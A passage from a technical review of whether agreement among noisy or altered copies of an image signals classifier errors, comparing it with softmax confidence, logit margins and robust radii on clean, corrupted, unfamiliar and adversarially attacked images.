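| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 49 of 50 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 50 of 50 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The jump between nine and ten agreeing copies shrinks from 0.22 to 0.07, and fifty unanimous copies now count for more than ten. Because most images have expected scores near 1, the rule may lower their scores too much. Adding half a copy to each side lowers them less and gives 0.84 for ten out of ten. The engineer has to refit $a$ after either correction.

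This correction accounts only for the uncertainty from having few copies. With a thousand unanimous copies, the corrected formula gives 0.96, and it approaches 1 as the number of copies grows, even if some of the unanimous predictions are stable errors. The number of such errors can be found only with labeled images. In the lookup table at the start, 95% of the unanimous predictions were right. Setting $a$ to 2.1 makes the corrected formula match that figure, but it then gives 0.88 when nine out of ten copies agree, where the table has 0.75. No single value of $a$ fits both rows, so the table is the better choice for a team with enough labeled images.

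### Vision-language models

Agreement is harder to define for vision-language models. They often generate their words partly at random, so two answers can differ even if the picture is the same. Two answers in different words can also mean the same thing.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes ten copies of a picture with added Gaussian noise and asks the model the same question about each. It groups answers that have the same meaning, even if they are worded differently, and measures how far apart the groups are in meaning. The noise had a standard deviation of 20, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 if pixel values run up to 255. On AOKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge, this measure detected wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80 for five open models.

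Ta and colleagues also separated the effect of the noise from that of random wording. Semantic entropy, an established score, measures how evenly repeated answers are spread over different meanings. Adding noise to the picture raised its AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 on the three models they compared. This is good evidence that pixel noise can expose errors that repeated questioning misses, but they tested only the ranking and did not convert their score into a probability.

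The evidence from a closed model is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues tested VL-Uncertainty, a method that alters both the picture and the question, on Gemini 3.8 Flash. They measured how well its score separated photographs with problems such as blur or poor lighting from clear ones. The AUROC was 0.51, against 0.59 for semantic entropy with the same sampling settings and no alterations. Answer length alone reached 0.76. But recognising a poor photograph is a different task from finding a wrong answer, and with 150 photographs in each group, the AUROC values are uncertain by 0.04 to 0.07.

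CLIP is a vision-language model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 64 rotated, shifted, cropped or mirrored copies of each image. They tried to find errors using the variance of CLIP's class probabilities across the copies, but the AUROC was 0.53 on photographs of flowers and 0.43 on pictures of human actions, where guessing would give 0.5. They suggest that CLIP's predictions stay very stable across copies even when wrong. But variance is a poor substitute for counting how many copies get the same label, because a low probability can vary little even while the label keeps changing.

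Rotation, the alteration that worked best for Pitas and Arbel, also needs more care when a model answers questions about images. *FESTA* (2025), a method for judging when to trust such models, counts an altered input as equivalent to the original only if the task and an ideal model's answer stay the same. Mirroring an image doesn't change whether it shows a frog, but it reverses the answer to whether a cat is to the left of a car. Weak pixel noise rarely changes the correct answer.

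For a closed model that charges for every query, training a separate network to estimate the probability that an answer is correct may be cheaper than making copies. *Pinocchio* trains a network that takes the question, the answer, any picture and the model's name, and returns that probability. The network needs only one answer from the closed model and reached an AUROC of 0.862 on answers it had not trained on, but its training required a large collection of answers already marked right or wrong.

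## Does agreement find errors that softmax confidence misses?

On ordinary test images, agreement rarely finds errors that softmax confidence misses. In a preprint covering 201 evaluations, Kalita and Singh found that softmax confidence detected errors better on average for every type of network. Counting how many altered copies kept the label did much worse. But a related measure of stability, the size of the smallest deliberate change that alters the label, has beaten softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, so a more precise agreement score might do better than the one they tested.

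### The comparison

Kalita and Singh made six copies of each image, each with one mild alteration: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, a slight blur, JPEG compression, or Gaussian noise at a level of 0.01. Label stability is the share of the six copies that the classifier labels the same as the original image. This is an agreement score, but only one of the six alterations uses random noise.

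Their second score, the consistency score, also uses softmax confidence. If $S$ is label stability and $D$ is the average change in softmax confidence between the image and its copies, the consistency score is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

For example, if five of the six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the consistency score is 0.89.

Each evaluation used 1,000 test images. Most of the networks were frozen, meaning Kalita and Singh took a network trained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer for each dataset. The table gives the average AUROC for error detection.

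| Networks | Evaluations | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen frozen networks of varied design | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Groups of five last layers on one network | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

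For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score was 0.057 worse than softmax confidence, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073. It was worse in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, which included everyday photographs and retinal scans. The order was the same by AURC, which was 0.055 for softmax confidence, 0.071 for the consistency score and 0.115 for label stability. The gap was smallest for the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, but even there the consistency score beat softmax confidence in only 3 of 42 evaluations.

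Scoring an image this way took 8 to 15 times as long as a single run of the network.

Kalita and Singh tried five alteration strengths on the fully trained networks, and the AUROC of the consistency score fell from 0.903 at the mildest to 0.755 at the strongest. When they used separate images to choose the strength, they selected the mildest in 40 of 42 runs. Even milder alterations might have worked slightly better, but Kalita and Singh didn't test any.

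The consistency score beats label stability partly because it can rank images that kept their label on all six copies. However, some of that ranking probably comes from the clean softmax confidence. With two classes, a small shift in the logits changes a confidence of 0.7 about 21 times as much as a confidence of 0.99. An image at 0.99 therefore gets a higher consistency score than one at 0.7, even if their logits moved by the same amount.

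### Errors made with high confidence

A score with a lower overall AUROC could still be useful if it caught errors with high softmax confidence. Kalita and Singh checked this on predictions with a softmax confidence of at least 0.9. Each run had about 600 such predictions, of which about 15 were wrong.

Label stability had an AUROC of 0.508 on these predictions, barely better than guessing. We would expect roughly this value if wrong predictions were only 1.6 percentage points more likely than correct ones to change label on at least one copy. The consistency score reached 0.692, but the logit margin, which needs no copies, reached 0.773. With only 15 errors, the AUROC from one run can easily be off by 0.08, so the average over runs is more informative than any single run.

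They also fitted a model that predicted correctness from softmax confidence and the logit margin together. Adding label stability raised its AUROC by 0.001. Adding the change in confidence as well lowered it by 0.001.

Agreement does differ from softmax confidence, however. Han and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish CIFAR-10 images with high estimated agreement from those with low agreement, and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of network was right only 58% of the time when it had to distinguish images with high and low softmax confidence. So agreement depends on visible features that are much less related to softmax confidence. These probably include the bright colours and strong contrast mentioned earlier, but they don't necessarily make a label more likely to be right.

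### Why the logit margin already covers most flips

To flip a label, an alteration has to bring some rival's logit level with that of the predicted class. Let $\gamma$ be the logit margin of the clean image and $\Delta$ the list of changes that the alteration causes in the logits. Kalita and Singh prove that a flip is possible only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

Here $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the length of the shift, the square root of the summed squared changes.

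The earlier network has logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "fox" and 0 for "owl", so its margin is 1. The shortest shift that brings "fox" level with "cat" lowers the "cat" logit by 0.5 and raises the "fox" logit by 0.5. Its length is 0.707, which is the margin divided by √2. No shorter shift can change the label, but some longer shifts also leave it unchanged. For example, adding 5 to all three logits is a shift of length 8.7, and the label is still "cat".

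Whether a noisy copy of an image keeps its label depends on the clean logits and on how the noise shifts them. A single run of the network already provides the clean logits, so the copies can add information only through the shift. The shift helps identify errors only if it tends to differ between right and wrong predictions that have the same clean logits.

Suppose 100 images have identical logits, and 80 of the predictions are right. If an alteration flips 10% of the right predictions and 10% of the wrong ones, it flips 8 right and 2 wrong. Before the flip, 80% of these predictions were right, the same as in the full set, so a flip doesn't help identify errors. If the alteration instead flips 5% of the right predictions and 30% of the wrong ones, it flips 4 right and 6 wrong. Only 40% of these predictions were right, so a flip is a useful warning of an error.

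Kalita and Singh prove in general that if the shifts don't depend on correctness once the clean logits are known, no score that combines agreement with the logits can have a higher AUROC than the best score from the logits alone. That best score need not be softmax confidence, so agreement could still detect errors better than softmax confidence when softmax makes poor use of the logits. In their comparison, however, the logit margin detected errors about as well as softmax confidence and also beat both scores based on copies.

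They tested the condition in 84 runs on the frozen convolutional networks and vision transformers. In each run, they sorted the images into ten groups by logit margin and measured how well a small average shift picked out the correct predictions within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Label stability did little better, with an AUROC of 0.535. So at a given margin, the logits of right and wrong predictions moved by nearly the same amount.

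This is good evidence about typical errors but weaker evidence about confident ones. The test left out any group with fewer than five correct or fewer than five incorrect predictions, which would exclude many of the groups with large margins. The length of the shift is also an imprecise measure, because it includes movements that don't bring any competing class closer.

### A guarantee from the clean margin

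The same inequality gives a way to predict that a label will survive the six alterations without making any copies of the new image. Kalita and Singh use a conformal method, which sets a threshold by ranking measurements from a separate set of images:

1. Make the six altered copies of 1,000 calibration images. No labels are necessary.
2. For each image, find the longest shift in its logits and multiply its length by √2.
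3. Sort the 1,000 results and take the 951st smallest as the threshold, for an error rate β of 0.05.
4. Run the classifier once on a new image. If its logit margin is above the threshold, certify that none of the six alterations would change its label.

A certified image can flip only if its own longest shift, multiplied by √2, exceeds the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, this happens at most 5% of the time. This limit may not hold if the source changes.

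| Error rate β | Images certified | Images certified that still flipped | Accuracy of certified images | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 0.10 | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The guarantee limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped. At an error rate of 0.05, with 23.2% of images certified, up to a fifth of the certified images could flip without violating the guarantee. In practice, about one in a thousand flipped.

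The rule is that safe because it assumes the whole shift could go towards closing the gap between the top two classes, which rarely happens. With the frozen convolutional networks, it certified only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images at this error rate, although these networks gave about 91% of the altered copies the same label as the original. With transformers on STL-10, it certified 63.5%.

Certified predictions are more accurate because they have large logit margins. The margin alone detects errors well, so an engineer who only wants accurate predictions can set a threshold on it directly. The certificate is useful when stability itself matters, for instance if a system will compress its images before classifying them. It covers only the six alterations, whereas the certified radius of a smoothed classifier covers every change up to a certain size, but computing that radius takes many thousands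 of runs per image.

### The limits of six copies

The results for label stability don't settle how well repeated Gaussian noise would work. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression flipped 21.7% of the labels of the frozen convolutional networks, and Gaussian noise flipped 6.1%. Across all six alterations, noise caused only about 12% of the flips. Label stability on these images therefore mostly measured sensitivity to JPEG compression, blur and rotation.

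Six copies also allow only seven different scores. Suppose 60% of wrong predictions and 10% of right ones change label on at least one copy. The remaining predictions all tie at a score of 1. Even if the changed predictions are in the best possible order, these ties limit the AUROC to 0.78.

More copies would break many of these ties, but the finer ranking might still not beat softmax confidence. The test at equal margins avoided ties, because the length of a shift can take any value, and it still found almost no difference between right and wrong predictions. But that test averaged over all six alterations and used a single draw of noise, so it could have missed a difference that appears only under Gaussian noise.

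Kalita and Singh therefore make a strong case against using a small set of mild alterations when softmax confidence is available. They leave open how a score from hundreds of noisy copies, at a noise level chosen for the network, would compare. Their result also matters less to users who receive only labels and so cannot use softmax confidence.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting labels

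One score based on altered copies did beat softmax confidence. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh averaged the softmax output over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image. The average reached an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for softmax confidence.

That figure can't be compared fairly with label stability, which used different alterations. The thirteen frozen networks of varied design allow a fairer comparison, because Kalita and Singh also counted labels across their test-time augmentation copies. Averaging scored 0.865, the same as softmax confidence from a single run, while counting scored only 0.742.

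Kalita and Singh attribute the difference to how well each method estimates the class probabilities. Averaging several softmax outputs can improve the network's estimate, while agreement gives a second, noisier estimate of the same probabilities.

The gain from averaging depends on whether the network can recognise the altered copies. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, trained four types of classifier on unaltered images from three medical collections, then averaged their outputs over 50 altered copies of each test image. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest drop was from 87.0% to 55.4%, for a ResNet-18 on images of bowel tissue. A majority vote did about as badly as averaging.

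Medeiros attributes much of the damage to batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that rescales signals using averages recorded during training. Altered images no longer match those averages, and the resulting errors don't cancel out over many copies. The images were only 28 × 28 pixels, so even a small rotation changed many of them. Larger photographs may be less affected. The experiments measured accuracy and calibration, not error detection, but a network that misclassifies most of the copies is unlikely to give a useful confidence score by either method.

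### The smallest change that alters the label

*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label, rather than adding random noise. It uses the size of this change, the robust radius, as a confidence score. This size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Unlike a certified radius, the robust radius is only an estimate, and it applies to the ordinary classifier.

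To estimate it, they use the network's gradients to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the predicted class less likely. They then change each value in that direction, all by the same amount, and search for the smallest amount that changes the label. This takes one gradient calculation and 25 runs of the network.

A faster version measures how quickly each rival gains on the predicted class as the pixels start to change. If $t$ is the predicted class and $s_i$ is the rate at which rival $i$ catches up, the estimate is

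$$r \approx \min_i \frac{z_t - z_i}{s_i}$$

where the minimum covers only rivals that are gaining. Suppose "cat" leads "fox" by 1 and "owl" by 2. If "fox" gains at a rate of 50 and "owl" at a rate of 200, they catch up after changes of 0.02 and 0.01. "Owl" is the nearer label, although "fox" is the runner-up and sets the logit margin. The radius can therefore rank images differently from the margin.

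For an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28, a wide convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the radius had an AUROC of 0.926, against 0.898 for softmax confidence. Its AURC was slightly better, at 0.0041 against 0.0044. ODIN, which adjusts the softmax temperature and slightly alters the image before computing the confidence, had a better AURC of 0.0035 and an AUROC of 0.913. The network was right 97.55% of the time, so these differences are based on about 200 errors. The radius and softmax results also come from separate experiments, in which the network may have been trained differently.

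Yan and Weng designed a training method, also called RAT, to make the radius more useful. It alters correctly classified images to make them harder to classify and misclassified images to make them easier. This is meant to push correct predictions away from the decision boundary and keep errors close to it. The table compares the two scores on networks trained this way.

| Dataset | Network | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, radius | AURC, softmax confidence | AURC, radius |
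|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.0024 | 0.0016 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.0038 | 0.0036 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.0411 | 0.0391 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.869 | 0.864 | 0.0692 | 0.0677 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.0650 | 0.0719 |

The radius did better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 by both AUROC and AURC. On CIFAR-100 it had the better AURC but not the better AUROC. On ImageNet, the largest and most realistic of the three datasets, it was worse on both. It even did worse there than softmax confidence from an ordinarily trained network, which had an AUROC of 0.864.

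When Yan and Weng removed predictions with low softmax confidence, every score became worse at finding the remaining errors. The radius declined the least and still performed well, while label stability fell close to chance.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, tested more directly whether distance adds anything to confidence. They compared the change needed to alter each image's label with the typical change for images of similar softmax confidence, then checked the images that needed unusually small changes. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the first 20 images checked contained four times as many errors as their confidence implied. If all 20 had a confidence of 0.9, for example, that would mean eight errors instead of two. A random selection contained about the expected number of errors.

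Bennette and colleagues removed all black cats from the training images so that the classifier would learn to associate light fur with cats. Most of the errors they found were dogs with light fur or on a light background. In their other two tests, they created errors by turning the test photographs grey and by training the classifier for too long. Distance can find errors that confidence misses when a classifier has a serious flaw, but it may help less with ordinary classifiers.

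### Do the two results conflict?

If the decision boundary were flat near every image, agreement across many noisy copies would rank images largely by their distance to the boundary. If that distance beats softmax confidence on such a network, this agreement score should too.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of networks. The radius clearly outperformed softmax confidence only on CIFAR-10, with networks trained fully on that dataset. Kalita and Singh ran their test at equal margins only on frozen networks, and their consistency score came closest to softmax confidence on the fully trained ones. On ImageNet, the radius did worse than softmax confidence, which does not conflict with their results.

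Precision could explain some of the rest. The radius can take any value, so it can rank images that would all have an agreement score of 1 on six noisy copies. If this is the main reason the radius succeeds, agreement should improve with more copies and a well-chosen noise level.

The other possibility is that the search finds errors that random noise misses. If errors, unlike correct predictions, often lie near thin spikes of another label like the one in the earlier example, the radius will detect those errors, but thousands of noisy copies will not.

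An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing all three scores on the same images, using many Gaussian copies at several noise levels and the networks on which the radius won. Neither study did this. Even if agreement outperformed softmax confidence there, users would still have to weigh it against the fast version of the radius. On the WideResNet-28 trained with RAT, this version reached an AUROC of 0.957 and processed 825 images per second, while softmax confidence processed 952. A score from 100 noisy copies would take about a hundred times as long as softmax confidence, so it would make sense mainly for users who can't obtain the network's gradients.

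## Does agreement help when the image is corrupted, unfamiliar or attacked?

Agreement helps most when something in the image has made the classifier confidently wrong. Kalita and Singh found that their agreement scores did worse than softmax confidence on clean images, but a score based on six mild alterations did better than softmax confidence on attacked images. It also beat the logit margin on images with pixel noise. Much of this benefit probably came from alterations that remove unwanted detail, such as blurring. Adding weak random noise helped with one kind of unfamiliar image but failed against strong attacks.

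On clean images, right and wrong predictions with the same logit margin changed in almost the same way when the image was altered, so the altered copies added little information beyond the margin. On a damaged image, the classifier may favour "cat" because of the cat or because of the damage, and the logits can be the same in both cases. An alteration that undoes part of the damage can help distinguish these cases.

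### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, each at five strengths. Kalita and Singh used it to test 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10. Across all corruptions, their consistency score, which combines label stability with the change in softmax confidence, detected errors with an AUROC of 0.828, slightly below the 0.835 for softmax confidence alone.

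The results behind the average vary widely by type of corruption. The consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of pixel noise. It was about 0.04 worse on blurred images, and similar or worse on weather effects and digital artefacts.

The networks were also most overconfident on noisy images, where their average softmax confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38. A network with that gap could have an average confidence of 0.90 but classify only 52% of the images correctly. Across the 19 corruptions, agreement tended to add more to softmax confidence when the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

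To measure how much agreement added, Kalita and Singh fitted a model that predicts correctness from both kinds of score. The gain in AUROC on noisy images depended on which labeled images they used to fit it:

| Images used to fit the model | Gain on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| All corruptions except noise | +0.002 |
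| Clean images only | +0.009 |

The model has to learn how much weight to give agreement. Softmax confidence is the better predictor on clean images, so a model fitted to them gains little from using anything else. Including agreement can also make the model worse if the fitting images are poorly chosen. When they included no blurred images, adding agreement lowered the model's AUROC on blurred images by 0.046.

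The consistency score needs no fitting, so a user who knows that an image is noisy could use it directly. A system might also measure the noise in each image and switch to the consistency score when the noise is high enough. Kalita and Singh did not test such a switch, and they found the score's advantage on noisy images using fully trained networks. On frozen networks with a different set of corruptions, the consistency score reached 0.737, against 0.815 for softmax confidence.

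Agreement is also a poor way to notice that images have become corrupted. Kalita and Singh set an alarm threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others. The alarm's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to shifted and unshifted data, was 0.76 with label stability and 0.94 with softmax confidence.

A method that makes no altered copies of the image may cope better with unforeseen changes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that a network's features can change without affecting its softmax confidence. Their score, CANARY, measures how typical some of this hidden variation is for the predicted class. They chose all its settings on ordinary images, yet it matched or improved error detection in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. The gains were larger on natural changes than on artificial corruptions. The count of 382 includes ties and doesn't show how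 large the typical gain was.

### Why removing noise works better than adding it

A slight blur was the most useful single alteration for noisy images. A consistency score from one blurred copy reached an AUROC of 0.878 on the noise corruptions, compared with 0.753 for the logit margin.

Suppose an image already contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding fresh noise at a level of 0.01 raises the total to only 0.1005, because the variances add:

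$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.01^2} = 0.1005$$

The copy contains nearly all the noise that misled the classifier, so a wrong label will usually survive.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This partly cancels noise that differs from pixel to pixel, but changes the object less because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Kalita and Singh used a 3 × 3 kernel with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, which gives the centre pixel a weight of 0.62. It reduces independent noise to 64% of its original strength, so 0.1 becomes 0.064. Blurring is therefore more likely to change a label that depended on the noise than one that depended on the object.

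This explanation also fits the poor result on blurred images. Neither a second slight blur nor any of the other five alterations can restore the lost detail. The best alteration therefore reverses the particular damage, so a designer has to know what kind of damage to expect. Much stronger added noise would change more labels, but it would also hide the object.

### Unfamiliar images

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigns one of ten labels to every image, even one that belongs to none of its classes (an out-of-distribution image). Every label is wrong for such an image, so the useful test is whether the confidence score is lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Here AUROC is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one.

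Kalita and Singh tried photographs of house numbers, which look very different from CIFAR-10, and images from CIFAR-100, which look similar but show other classes. They also calculated a noise-only score, which applies the consistency formula to a single noisy copy at a noise level of 0.01.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Noise-only score | 0.910 | 0.846 |
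| Consistency score, six alterations | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Label stability, six alterations | 0.684 | 0.725 |

The noise-only score beat softmax confidence on house numbers in 39 of 42 runs. Kalita and Singh had not predicted this result, and it comes from one unfamiliar dataset, so it needs repeating on others. On CIFAR-100, the harder comparison, the noise-only score was slightly worse.

The result is also only weak evidence for counting labels. With one noisy copy, most images would tie on a plain agreement score, so the noise-only score probably worked mostly because of the change in softmax confidence.

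Noise may change a network's output more on unfamiliar images because training encourages stable outputs only on familiar ones. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) give this reason for their method in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Instead of adding random noise, the method changes the image in small steps chosen to lower the network's confidence, and uses the lowest confidence it finds as the score. Confidence should stay fairly high for a familiar image and drop more for an unfamiliar one.

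With an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the search raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.915 to 0.924 on house numbers and from 0.872 to 0.882 on CIFAR-100. The improvement was larger at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, where the search cut the share of CIFAR-100 images that were also accepted from 53% to 38%. On handwritten digits, however, the AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.910.

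Chen and colleagues found an improvement on images similar to those where a single noisy copy had not helped. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive. A directed search can find a weakness that random noise is unlikely to reveal, but it requires the network's gradients.

### Attacked images

Kalita and Singh attacked their 14 fully trained networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of making adversarial examples. The attack's budget is the largest change it may make to any pixel value. A budget of 2/255 allows a change of up to two levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

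The table gives the AUROC for separating clean images from attacked ones. A good score is higher for clean images. The last row measures how far the network's features move between the image and its six altered copies.

| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score, six alterations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
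| Label stability, six alterations | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Noise-only score | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Softmax confidence failed because the attack made the network very confident in the wrong label. The consistency score beat it in all 42 runs at every budget, as Kalita and Singh had predicted. It was also much better at ranking errors in a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.32 at the smallest budget. Label stability alone, which is a plain count over six alterations, also did well and found errors that softmax confidence missed. The movement of the features was an even better detector, but measuring it requires access to the network's internals.

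An attacker who knows the detector can evade it, but in Kalita and Singh's test, having to evade the detector cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 6% at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

The noise-only score, by contrast, had an AUROC of 0.061 at the largest budget, so an attacked image scored higher than a clean one in about 94% of pairs. The attacked images were more stable under this noise than the clean ones.

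Noise at a level of 0.01 moves an image only about 0.01 towards a flat boundary, while an attacker can move it much further by choosing the direction. If the attack leaves the image 0.05 beyond that boundary, the noise will restore the original label about three times in ten million.

Small random noise therefore mainly reveals whether an image is very close to a boundary. A weak attack may leave the image close to the boundary, but a stronger one can push it well into the wrong class. A clean image near a boundary then looks more suspicious than the attacked one. Flagging very stable images instead wouldn't help, because it would also flag many of the classifier's best predictions. At the smallest attack budget, where the AUROC was above 0.5, this reversed rule would be slightly worse than guessing.

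The six-alteration score probably worked because blur and JPEG compression remove some of the attacker's changes. Kalita and Singh didn't report separate results for those two alterations on attacked images, but an earlier experiment supports this explanation. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10 images altered by eleven attacks, the filter raised accuracy from 2% to 77%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

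### When added noise does reveal an attack

Noise can detect attacks well if they stop near the decision boundary. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) tested this on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, using networks that chose between two classes, such as healthy and diseased. They added Gaussian noise to each image eight times, usually at a level of 0.03, and took the median change in the network's output. They flagged an image when this median was more than twice the standard deviation of the changes in clean images.

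Averaged over three networks, three datasets and four attacks, the method detected 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. But each attack stopped as soon as the label changed, which probably left many images just beyond the decision boundary, where noise easily affects the output. Kalita and Singh's attack was instead designed to make the error as large as possible within its budget. The medical test also used noise three times as strong.

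The 94.8% covers only successful attacks on images that the networks had classified correctly before the attack. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also tested one chest X-ray network with failed attacks included, and the method detected 86.1%. They argue that a noise-resistant attack would be difficult to create, but they did not try to create one.

Noise can even reveal a strong attack if the detector uses the logits. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were on average 0.37 from the nearest decision boundary, compared with 0.27 for natural images. Adding noise generally didn't restore the original label. It did, however, raise the original class's probability faster than that of any other rival. Their detector measures this movement:

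1. Record the logit gap between the predicted class and each rival.
2. Add random noise many times and calculate the average change in each gap.
3. Compare each change with the usual change for that pair of classes.
4. Flag the image if one rival gains unusually strongly on the predicted class.

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a cat photograph "fox". Noise may reduce the lead of "fox" over "cat" from 10 to 6 without changing the label. The agreement score would still be 1, but a detector that compares this drop of 4 with the normal drop of 1 can flag the image. It can also suggest "cat" as the original label.

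On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the largest that Kalita and Singh used, the detector caught 99.1% of attacked images for the strongest network and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues used several types and strengths of noise, with 256 draws for each, so the number of draws and the strength of the noise may explain part of the difference. But they report that fewer draws with one well-chosen type of noise worked nearly as well, so much of the useful information must have been in how the logits moved, which is lost when only the labels are counted.

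### What later tests found

Xu and colleagues built feature squeezing, one of the best-known detectors based on changed predictions. It compares the softmax output for the original image with the output for a copy with less detail, made for instance by smoothing the image or reducing the number of colours. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and "fox" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the score is 1.4. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would flag this image.

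The best combination of squeezing methods detected 84.5% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The median filter alone detected 83.6%, so the other methods added little. Detection ranged from 21% for a simple one-step attack to 100% for several slower ones, but the rate for each attack comes from only about 50 images.

These tests used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and Xu and colleagues said that its resistance to informed attackers needed further work. Later that year, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) concluded that feature squeezing was not an effective defence against such attackers. Roth and colleagues tested their detector against an informed attacker, and the detection rate for their strongest network fell from 99.1% to 71.4%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes later work that found more flaws in the method.

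A mathematical result gives a more general reason for caution. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector able to handle every change up to a distance ε could be turned into a classifier that resists every change up to ε/2. Such a detector must label the original image correctly, and must either reject each altered version or label it correctly. The classifier works as follows:

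1. Give the detector an image that someone has changed by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts it, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within that distance.
3. Return the label of the image found. It is at most ε from the original, so the detector must have labeled it correctly.

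The search is too slow for practical use with a deep network, but the proof can be used to check published claims. If a detector worked for 90% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, a classifier with 90% accuracy under attack at 4/255 could in principle be built. The best classifiers at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art. Later tests had already broken many of these detectors completely.

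The proof concerns informed attackers, so it doesn't rule out detectors that catch only standard attacks. Detectors can also combine agreement with other signals. *AEGIS* (2026), a detector for vision sensors, uses the share of altered copies that disagree with the majority label, along with other measures such as how much the network's features change.

A detector can produce many false alarms when image quality changes, even if it faces only standard attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector flagged about 4.5% of images with random noise of size 8/255, but 17.5% when the noise was 32/255. The noise had not changed the classifier's label on any of these images. An engineer therefore needs to check the threshold on images from the actual camera, including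 noisy ones.

False alarms matter especially when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 images have been attacked, and a detector catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 3% of clean images. It will catch nine or ten attacks and flag about 300 clean images, so roughly 97% of its warnings will be false.

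## When does a wrong label survive the noise?

A wrong label survives when the mistake comes from something the noise doesn't change, such as a skewed set of training images or a misleading background. The same classifier labels every noisy copy, so it repeats the mistake.

### One classifier, many votes

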